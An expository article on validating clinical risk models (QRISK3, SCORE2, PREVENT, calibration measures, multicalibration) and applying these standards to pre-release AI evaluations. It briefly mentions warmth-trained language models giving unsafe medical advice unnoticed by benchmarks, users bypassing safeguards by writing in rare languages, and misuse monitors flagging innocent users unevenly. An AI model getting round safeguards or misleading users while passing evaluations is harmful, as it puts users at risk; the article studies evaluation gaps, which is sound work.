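# Clinical validation standards such as TRIPOD as a check on subgroup calibration in AI evaluations before release

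## Clinical risk models and AI evaluations

A clinical prediction model, or risk model, is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having a health outcome now or developing one later. Doctors use these models to decide whom to refer for tests and whom to treat. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 731 studies of covid-19 models from the first year of the pandemic alone. Because a wrong risk estimate can lead to the wrong treatment, epidemiologists compare a model's predicted risks with patients' actual outcomes, both overall and in groups such as women or older people.

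AI companies test a new system before releasing it, but the results are useful only to the extent that they hold for the people, languages and tasks the system is later used with. Some researchers writing standards for these tests have looked to medicine, where similar problems arose earlier.

### How researchers build and test a risk model

QRISK3, a familiar clinical risk model, estimates the chance that a person free of cardiovascular disease will develop it within ten years, counting coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke and transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends it. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, ethnic origin, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and more than a dozen other facts, and the calculator returns a percentage. National guidelines treat 10% or more as high risk, so a small change to the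 formula can move a patient across that threshold. One example patient, a 44-year-old heavy smoker who has migraines, scores 9.2% with the older set of predictors and 11% with a newer set that includes migraine.

*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) used the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 general practices in England to build its model. The model is a Cox proportional hazards regression, which estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the rate at which people fall ill. At average age, for example, type 2 diabetes multiplied the rate by about 2.9 in women and 2.4 in men. The model combines these multipliers with a baseline risk to calculate each person's probability of falling ill.

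The discrimination and calibration of those probabilities both matter. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. Researchers usually report it as the c statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 people a risk of 12%, about 12 of them should have the outcome.

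A model can do well on the first and badly on the second, as three invented patients show:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ten-year risk | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| Predicted risk | 2% | 6% | 12% |

The model ranks the patients perfectly but predicts half the correct risk for each. A doctor who offers treatment when the predicted risk is at least 10% would treat patient C but miss patient B. The c statistic would not reveal the error, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, and halving them all does not change their order.

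Testing begins with the data used to develop the model. Measured performance on that data is nearly always too high, because the model has fitted chance patterns in the sample along with the real one. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a trial of 20,207 injured patients. A model predicting death in hospital had a c statistic of 0.815 when developed on all the patients. When the model was developed and tested on the same small samples, the c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

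Internal validation corrects for this optimism within the original population. Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, in which researchers draw new samples at random from the original patients, rebuild the model in each one, and measure how much worse it performs on the full original data. They then subtract the average drop from the original performance estimate.

External validation tests the finished model on data from a different time, place or population. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) describe it as a sequence of steps that starts with obtaining a high-quality dataset and ends with assessing the model's clinical usefulness. They call such studies important but often neglected.

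QRISK3 has had several tests of this kind, with mixed results. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues tested it on 2.67 million patients from 328 practices they had held back. These new patients came from the same database, so the test was close to an internal one. The c statistic was 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. The average predicted risk was 4.7% in women, against 5.8% observed, and 6.4% in men, against 7.5% observed. They judged the model well calibrated, mainly because predicted and observed risks tracked each other closely from the lowest-risk tenth of patients to the highest.

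Jordan, Rathod-Mistry and colleagues (2023), in *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain*, applied QRISK3 to 374,917 people who had seen a general practitioner about chest pain and left without a diagnosis. QRISK3 ranked their risk well, with a c statistic of 0.79, but predicted only about half the risk observed. Part of that shortfall may be because the study also counted heart failure and several other conditions that QRISK3 is not designed to predict. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested QRISK3 and its European and American counterparts on UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million people, and found that the models instead overestimated risk, most of all in older participants.

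So the same formula can underpredict risk in one population and overpredict it in another. This is why the TRIPOD+AI statement includes the sentence "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A validation study shows how a model performed in certain patients at a certain time, so the model needs to be checked again in each new population. The same reasoning applies to groups within a population. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Framingham score, then recommended in Britain, overpredicted risk in men of every age. Epidemiologists look for such errors by checking subgroup calibration, meaning calibration within each defined group.

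### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) likens evaluations to standardised exams, with criteria fixed in advance so that systems can be compared. It contrasts them with more open-ended assessments, which are closer to essays.

Capability tests measure what a system can do. The evaluator gives it questions or tasks and reports the share it gets right. Some capability tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Propensity tests measure how a system tends to behave when it has a choice, such as how often it deceives a user. A low score is hard to interpret on either kind of test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence from performance: a system may fail a task it can do, for example because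 the evaluator prompted it badly.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. Anyone can mark a multiple-choice test against a key. OpenAI made a benchmark called ProtocolQA more realistic by having its model answer in its own words, but such answers need a grader, which may be a human expert or another AI model. The grader's verdicts serve as the outcome data, as hospital and death records do for QRISK3.

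Developers publish the results in a model report, also called a system card, which usually appears with the product. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and a *Safety overview*, which disclosed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Nearly three weeks later, on 22 September, OpenAI added Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment evaluations, according to the change log of its system card (2026). An outside reader could not have used either set of results to influence the launch.

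Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and results afterwards. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that both the American and the European guidance rely mainly on capability tests, which do not directly measure the risk that a model poses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) recommends continuing to test after release, because users and their habits change. Continued testing is sensible, as it is for hospitals' risk models, but it finds errors only after people have been exposed to them.

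### TRIPOD and the appeal to medicine

The 2012 review *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research* found that few of the prediction studies it examined reported calibration. In 2015 a group of methodologists published TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis), a checklist of 37 items that a study should disclose. It dealt mainly with regression models.

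Machine learning then made models much quicker to produce and often harder to inspect. Work on a successor to the 2015 TRIPOD checklist began in 2019. Its organisers surveyed researchers, clinicians, regulators and others in two rounds. In the second, 200 people from 27 countries responded, and the organisers settled the new list at a meeting in July 2022. TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, replaced the 2015 checklist. Its 27 main items cover both regression and machine learning and give more attention to fairness between groups.

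Both versions are reporting guidelines that list what authors must disclose but set no required level of performance. Good reporting lets critics find a study's weaknesses but doesn't correct them. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues followed TRIPOD in their QRISK3 study, but Kastrati and colleagues still rated the model at high risk of bias, partly because doctors had not assessed some predictors systematically in every patient.

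McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want the same openness in AI evaluation. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, they propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They say that model reports often omit basic details of method, and that staff run and review the tests under intense time pressure. They cite CONSORT, the guideline for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent, but warn that not every lesson from other fields will carry over.

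TRIPOD is arguably a closer precedent than standards for clinical trials, which test whether a treatment works. It covers validation studies, which test whether numbers obtained in one group of people hold in another, and readers of a model report need to know this too.

### The argument for borrowing clinical norms

The case for using clinical norms in this way comes down to a conditional claim. They can check subgroup calibration before an AI system is released if:

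1. each subgroup has enough data;
2. the evaluation states a prediction;
3. its sample matches the population of use;
4. graders label outcomes equally well in each subgroup;
5. the results reach someone who can act on them before release.

Even a large study can have too little data on a subgroup. The QRISK3 validation cohort included 2.67 million people, but only 134 were men with lupus. At the average man's observed risk of 7.5%, about ten of them would develop cardiovascular disease over a full ten years of follow-up, and half of the cohort was followed for less than four and a half years. Dividing an AI evaluation of a few thousand questions by language and type of task can likewise leave too few questions in some groups.

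Checking calibration requires a prediction, which is easy to overlook because every clinical risk model supplies one. If QRISK3 gives patients an 11% risk, researchers can later check whether about 11 in 100 of them fell ill. A benchmark score of 80% describes only the answers to the benchmark's questions. Before it can be compared with later outcomes for a subgroup, such as users asking medical questions in Portuguese, someone has to state what error rate it implies for that group.

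The chest-pain study illustrates the condition about the sample by showing that a model can be close to accurate for the general population but very inaccurate for a group that differs from it. In AI, Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data. An evaluation conducted in English would miss this, however many questions it contained. Many of a new AI system's users and uses also appear only after release, whereas the patients QRISK3's developers needed were already in the records.

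Labeling errors can go unnoticed. Kastrati and colleagues found that 12 of the 45 cohorts behind SCORE2, the European heart-risk model, had not recorded non-fatal events, so a person who survived a heart attack counted as healthy. Any group concentrated in those cohorts would seem to have a lower risk than it did. Similarly, if an AI grader misses harmful answers in one language, the model being evaluated could look safest in that language.

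The last condition applies to models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone will be able to download. The people who decide on the launch must learn of any subgroup error while they can still delay it, because the developer usually cannot recall the weights afterward. A developer can withdraw or correct a system that it runs on its own servers. Similarly, a calibration study of a heart-risk model is useful whenever it arrives, since doctors can change the formula or stop using it.

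## Calibration and how it is measured

QRISK3 did well on one check of calibration, since its predictions rose in step with observed risks, but less well on another, since they were too low on average. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues ordered such checks by defining four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. A model that meets one level also meets those below it.

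### The four levels

Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall event rate. Researchers usually check it with the O/E ratio:

O/E = number of observed events ÷ sum of the predicted probabilities

The sum of the predicted probabilities is the expected number of events. The ratio of observed to expected events is above 1 when the model underestimates risk and below 1 when it overestimates risk. For the women in the QRISK3 study, the ratio was about 1.23. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) found the same ratio for ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the predicted probabilities added up to only about 353.

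The O/E ratio is easy to understand, and it is the only check available when a forecast is a single rate, as it may be when predicting how often an AI system will misbehave. It is also a weak check. A model that gave every patient the average risk would pass, but a doctor could not use it to decide whom to treat.

Weak calibration adds a check on the spread of the predictions. An overfitted model tends to give risks that are too close to 0 or 100%. Statisticians measure this with the logistic recalibration model:

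logit(p observed) = a + b × logit(p predicted)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of about 2.2, while 50% has a logit of 0. Researchers fit the equation to the validation data by logistic regression, using each patient's prediction and actual outcome. The coefficient b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

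The calibration intercept is a when researchers fix b at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk overall. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right, but its intercept was 0.81. On average, the true odds of cancer were therefore about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%.

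A worked example shows what a poor slope does. Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.5. Halving the logarithm of the odds is the same as taking their square root. A patient with a predicted risk of 90% has predicted odds of 9 to 1, so the observed odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Predicted risk | Predicted odds | Observed odds | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
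| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |

If a model predicted a 10% risk for half the patients and a 90% risk for the other half, but the actual event rates were 25% and 75%, the average prediction and the overall event rate would both be 50%. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio would be 1, although every prediction was wrong by 15 percentage points.

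Moderate calibration is calibration in the ordinary sense, required at every predicted risk r:

P(outcome | predicted risk = r) = r, for every value of r

A model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still fail this test, because two numbers cannot describe every shape of error. In 2016 Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on an interaction between two predictors, then fitted a model that left the interaction out. The intercept and slope were perfect on the data used to fit the model, as they always are with standard logistic regression, but the observed risks differed from the predicted ones over parts of the range.

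Strong calibration requires the right risk for every combination of predictor values:

P(outcome | predictor values = x) = predicted risk for x, for every x

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for 1,000 people, half of whom have a true risk of 10% and half a true risk of 30%. The model is moderately calibrated at 20%, yet its prediction is wrong for everyone. If age separates the two halves, researchers will find the error only by checking calibration within age groups.

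Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. To achieve it, a model would need exactly the right mathematical form, including every nonlinear effect and every interaction between predictors, and no such "true" model may exist. A model's coefficients are also estimated from a finite sample, so they contain some error, and together these errors tend to make predictions too extreme. Clinics also measure predictors with some error, which can differ in size between clinics.

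Researchers could not confirm strong calibration even if a model had it. In one simulation, patients had only four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. In a validation sample of 100 patients, many combinations had a single patient and therefore an observed risk of either 0% or 100%. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, the results for the combinations were still scattered. Predicted and observed risks matched almost perfectly only with 10 million patients for development and 10 million for validation. A model that includes a continuous predictor such as blood pressure may have as many combinations as patients.

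### Drawing and reading a calibration plot

Moderate calibration is a more realistic aim, and researchers check it with a calibration plot, which shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where its curve lies above the diagonal and overestimates risk where the curve lies below it. In the worked example, the model's curve would lie above the diagonal for predictions under 50% and below it for predictions over 50%.

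Researchers can observe whether a patient had the event, but not the patient's probability of having it. They therefore estimate the observed frequency at a predicted risk of, say, 30% with a smoothing method such as loess, which draws on the outcomes of patients with similar predictions. A confidence band around the resulting calibration curve shows how precise the estimate is. A histogram along the bottom shows how many patients had each predicted risk, so readers can tell whether an error at 80% affects thousands of people or a handful. Riley and colleagues also recommend a square plot with evenly spaced axes, since stretching an axis can hide errors.

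*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) describes a plot with a different band, which shows how far the curve could stray by chance if the model were perfectly calibrated. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. The method assumes that observed risk never falls as predicted risk rises, and it uses the data to group the predictions.

Many published plots instead divide the patients into ten equal groups and show one point for each. Riley and colleagues demonstrate the weakness of this method with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, which they tested on 38,642 patients. The smoothed curve showed good calibration for predictions up to 15%, but the model overestimated risks above 20%. Where it predicted more than 30%, the observed risks were roughly 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted.

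Most of these patients had low predicted risks, so nine of the ten groups fell below 20%. The average prediction in the tenth group was about 40%. A plot of the ten points would therefore have left out the predictions above 40%, where the errors were largest. The number of groups is also arbitrary, and researchers can choose a number that makes their model look better.

The heart attack model had an almost perfect O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. Riley and colleagues found the reverse for a breast cancer recurrence model, which had a reasonable slope of 1.10 but an O/E ratio of 1.27. A reader who saw only the better number for either model would have thought it well calibrated.

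### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

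*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes ECE as the most common measure of model calibration. For a language model, the prediction is usually the model's confidence in its own answer, and the outcome is whether the answer was right. A low ECE then means that the model's confidence was reliable on the test questions, but does not predict how often the model will fail its users.

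The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so ECE does not show whether the predicted risks were too high or too low. In the worked example, with half the patients at 10% and half at 90%, ECE would be 0.15. It would also be 0.15 for a model that underestimated every patient's risk by 15 percentage points, although that model would need a different correction.

Models can have similar ECEs but opposite calibration faults. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares several models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. One had an ECE of 0.099 and a calibration slope of 0.65, so its predictions were too extreme. Another had an ECE of 0.082 and a slope of 1.49, so its predictions were too close to the average. The confidence intervals around the two ECEs overlapped widely.

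An average can also hide large errors that affect few people. For the heart attack model, Riley and colleagues calculated the integrated calibration index, which averages the gaps along the smoothed curve instead of across bins. It was only 0.017, because few patients had the high predictions that were badly wrong. Where large errors are especially harmful, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap.

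Errors within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a bin covers predictions from 0 to 20%. Half of its patients have a predicted risk of 5%, the other half have a predicted risk of 15%, and 10% of each half fall ill. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 10%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though all its predictions are wrong.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true ECE without assumptions about the data. They propose a measure that needs no bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and multiplies each case's error, the outcome minus the prediction, by the error of the next case. Neighbouring errors tend to be positive where predictions are too low and negative where they are too high, so the products are positive on average in both situations and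 average zero when the model is calibrated. The result is still a single number, and it does not show whether predictions are too high or too low.

### Decisions at a threshold

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call calibration the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics because researchers often neglect it and errors can lead to the wrong treatment. Their main example compares two heart-risk models on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated. A version of the Framingham score ranked patients slightly better (c statistic 0.776, versus 0.771 for QRISK2) but overestimated their risk. At the 20% treatment threshold then in use, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 206 for the Framingham model.

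To judge whether such differences matter, researchers compare the good and harm that follow from using a model. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Net benefit uses this exchange rate. For a threshold t and N patients,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues simulated a model with a calibration slope of 0.5, as in the worked example. The correct model and the overconfident one both had a c statistic of 0.746, but at a 10% threshold, net benefit fell from 0.231 with the correct model to 0.204 with the overconfident one. The overconfident model gave a patient whose true risk was 25% a prediction of 10%, so a doctor following it would have failed to treat anyone with a true risk between 10% and 25%. About 30% of the simulated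 patients had the outcome, so treating everybody would have had a net benefit of about 0.227, higher than using the overconfident model.

Van Calster and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model is moderately calibrated, treating only patients whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold t gives at least as much net benefit as treating everyone or no one. Treating a patient with predicted risk r adds (r − t) ÷ (1 − t) to net benefit on average, which is positive above the threshold and negative below it. Weak calibration does not guarantee this result. The proof concerns averages across a population, so people in a particular subgroup could still be worse off.

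Some calibration errors do little harm. The heart attack model was badly wrong mainly for patients with very high predicted risks, and Riley and colleagues think doctors would probably treat those patients the same way if they knew the correct risk. Calibration was very good for predicted risks between 5% and 10%, where a decision threshold is more likely to fall. A calibration plot is therefore easier to interpret when readers know which decisions depend on the predictions.

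### Recalibration

Researchers can often repair a poorly calibrated model without building a new one. The simplest repair changes only the model's intercept, which raises or lowers the odds for all patients by the same factor and restores mean calibration. Logistic recalibration also corrects the slope, by putting each old prediction into the recalibration equation and using the result as the new prediction. In the worked example, it would replace 90% with 75% and 10% with 25%. Machine learning researchers use a similar method called Platt scaling.

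Logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the c statistic. It also does not guarantee moderate calibration, because some of the model's coefficients may be further off than others. Researchers can then re-estimate all the coefficients from new data, but this needs a larger sample.

The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model that needed refitting. Researchers developed the model to diagnose obstructed coronary arteries, using data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 there, so its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme. They were too high even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the original data (31%). Refitting the model improved its calibration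 in Innsbruck.

ADNEX shows how recalibration can change decisions. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% when deciding whether a patient needs more advanced surgery. The table compares the results for the 894 women at that threshold, with the recalibrated counts worked out from the published rates:

| | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours above the threshold | 414 of 434 | 427 of 434 |
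| Benign tumours above the threshold | 164 of 460 | 269 of 460 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The recalibrated model would have identified 13 more cancers, but 105 more women with benign tumours would have had advanced surgery. If nine unnecessary operations offset the benefit of finding one cancer, those 105 operations offset about 12 of the 13 cancers. The net gain was only about one cancer, even though the original model had greatly underestimated the number of cancers, because most of the women with cancer already had predicted risks above 10%.

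After recalibration, ADNEX had an O/E ratio and a slope of exactly 1, which was inevitable because the researchers estimated and tested the correction on the same women. Only a test on new patients could show whether the correction holds elsewhere.

### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues advise against using accuracy as a measure, partly because ADNEX's accuracy fell after its probabilities improved. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, while a 10% threshold implies that the missed cancer is nine times worse. In their simulation, making the correct model overconfident raised its accuracy from 41% to 63%. They call a measure "proper" if, on average, no incorrect model can score better than the correct one. Accuracy and the F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning, are not proper at most thresholds that doctors use.

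Their 2024 guidance reviews 32 measures and recommends four things for every report:

- the c statistic;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit across a range of thresholds;
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome.

The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four. The 2024 guidance treats the O/E ratio, intercept, slope and ECE as optional because each describes calibration only partially. Riley and colleagues would include the O/E ratio, intercept and slope, with confidence intervals, but they too consider the plot essential. In the TRIPOD+AI glossary, Collins and colleagues also recommend a plot with a smoothed curve.

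These methodologists also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which was once a common way to assess calibration. It compares predicted and observed events in groups of patients and produces a p value. The test can miss a serious error in a small study and flag a trivial one in a very large study. The p value also does not show the size or direction of the error.

Many researchers have not followed this advice. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a 2020 review, found that 82% of external validation articles reported discrimination, but only 18% assessed calibration and 5% included a calibration plot. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery, studies of machine learning models in medicine still omit calibration more often than any other measure.

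## Subgroup calibration and the data it needs

Errors in two groups can cancel out even when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 patients a 10% risk:

| | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 800 | 640 | 0.8 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 200 | 360 | 1.8 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The actual risks are 8% in group A and 18% in group B. Across all 10,000 patients, the O/E ratio, the calibration plot and the ECE would look perfect. But a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of at least 15% would treat nobody, while a correct model would put all of group B above that threshold.

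### Heart-risk scores in different ethnic groups

Errors of this kind occur in models that doctors use. SCORE2, the European heart-risk model, has four versions for countries with different levels of heart disease, and none of them takes account of ethnicity or income. Kist, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population*, tested it on the records of about 155,000 people aged 40 to 70 around The Hague. They linked medical records to the national statistics office's data on country of origin and household income. The low-risk version, which is meant for the Netherlands, predicted 5,495 cardiovascular events, but 6,966 occurred. The O/E ratios varied widely between groups:

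| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Dutch origin | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Surinamese origin | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Highest fifth of incomes | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Surinamese origin and low income | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The version for moderate-risk countries had an O/E ratio of 1.02 in this population, so a check on the whole population would have favoured it. But it would have underestimated the risk for Surinamese men, for whom even the high-risk version had a ratio of 1.45. Part of this underestimation may be due to missing data on smoking. Smoking status was missing for half the patients, and the researchers counted those patients as non-smokers, which lowers the predicted risks and raises the O/E ratio.

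PREVENT, the American Heart Association's newer set of equations, underestimates risk for White adults and overestimates it for Asian adults. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 members of a Californian health system for up to ten years. Their results for the basic version convert to O/E ratios of 1.19 for White adults and 0.85 for Asian adults. The ratio also differed within the Asian group, at 0.94 for Filipino adults and 0.72 for Korean adults. These errors were not visible in the c statistic, which was 0.76 for White adults and 0.77 for Asian adults.

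A fuller version of PREVENT adds blood sugar, neighbourhood deprivation and a marker of kidney damage. It improved calibration for Asian adults, bringing their ratio to 1.04, but worsened it for White adults, raising theirs to 1.59. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, a 2025 study of more than 361,000 patients, reported more favourable results, with calibration slopes close to 1 in every ethnic group. The two results may not conflict, because predictions can have a slope near 1 and still be too high or too low on average.

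### Calibration and equal error rates

A model can predict the right average risk for each group and still make more mistakes about one group than another. A well-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Critics replied that the scores were well calibrated because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

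Both sides were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how, using data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Her explanation links four quantities:

- the base rate p, which is the share of a group that reoffends;
- the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend;
- the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk;
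- the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.

In any group,

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white defendants. If a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A different threshold for one group could make the false positive rates equal, but the false negative rates would then differ. As long as the PPV is equal and the base rates differ, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

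Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, without a threshold. They considered three conditions: predictions are calibrated within each group, people without the outcome have the same average prediction in both groups, and so do people with the outcome.

A little algebra shows the conflict. Let x be the average prediction for people without the outcome and y the average for people with it. In a calibrated group, the average prediction equals the base rate p, so

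(1 − p)x + py = p

and therefore x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The one exception is a perfect model, for which x is 0 and y is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

In the example of groups A and B, recalibration would give everyone in group A a risk of 8% and everyone in group B 18%. At a 10% treatment threshold, doctors would then treat all 1,640 people in group B who were going to stay healthy, and none of the 640 people in group A who were going to fall ill. Better predictors would reduce both kinds of error but not make them equal.

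Some theorists still put calibration first. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defend it with an example about weather forecasts. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. On dry days, the first city had a much higher forecast chance of rain than the second, but the forecasts were as good as anyone could expect because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

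That defence is strong when a doctor has to weigh a patient's risk against the harm of treatment, because the doctor needs an accurate estimate of that risk. It is weaker when a false alarm is the harm. For example, an AI developer might use a monitor to flag conversations that look like attempts at misuse. If misuse is more common in one region, a monitor with the same PPV and false negative rate everywhere will wrongly flag a larger share of innocent users there. Checking subgroup calibration would not reveal this, so a developer should also report error rates by group.

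### Multicalibration

A model can also be calibrated for a group without serving its members well. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that predicts the same chance of repaying a loan for everyone in a poor community, equal to the community's average. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but its most creditworthy members cannot borrow.

Checks on one attribute at a time can miss errors too. Suppose a model gives everyone a 10% risk in a population with equal numbers in four groups:

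| | Actual risk | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 5% | 0.5 |
| Older women | 15% | 1.5 |
| Younger men | 15% | 1.5 |
| Older men | 5% | 0.5 |

The average risk is 10% among women, men, younger people and older people. Separate checks by sex and by age would therefore find no problem, even though every prediction is wrong.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group in a chosen collection, however much the groups overlap. For a tolerance α, every group S and every predicted risk v, it requires that

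|average true risk of members of S with prediction v − v| ≤ α

The definition exempts a share α of each group, because some predicted values apply to very few people. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give everyone a starting prediction. The original version starts at 50%, but researchers can start from an existing model's predictions.
2. Take each group in turn and divide its members into narrow intervals of predicted risk. Skip any interval with too few people.
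3. In each remaining interval, compare the average prediction with the event rate estimated from the data.
4. If the gap is too large, shift every prediction in that interval by the size of the gap.
5. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing, then replace the predictions in each interval with their average.

In the four-group example, the collection would have to include the combinations of age and sex. The algorithm would then lower the predictions for younger women and older men to 5% and raise the others to 15%.

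A correction for older people can worsen the calibration for women, so the algorithm may need several passes. It always finishes, because each correction reduces the total squared error between the predictions and the true risks by at least a minimum amount. Overall accuracy falls only slightly, if at all, and may improve.

The amount of data needed depends much less on the number of groups than on their size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved an upper bound on the required sample size that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Halving the smallest group's share of the population multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance for calibration error multiplies it by about 45.

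In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied the method to two clinical models, the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease and FRAX for fractures. They used data from more than a million patients for each model and defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly in many groups. Recalibration reduced the variance of mean calibration between groups by 98.8% for the heart model and 94.3% for the fracture model.

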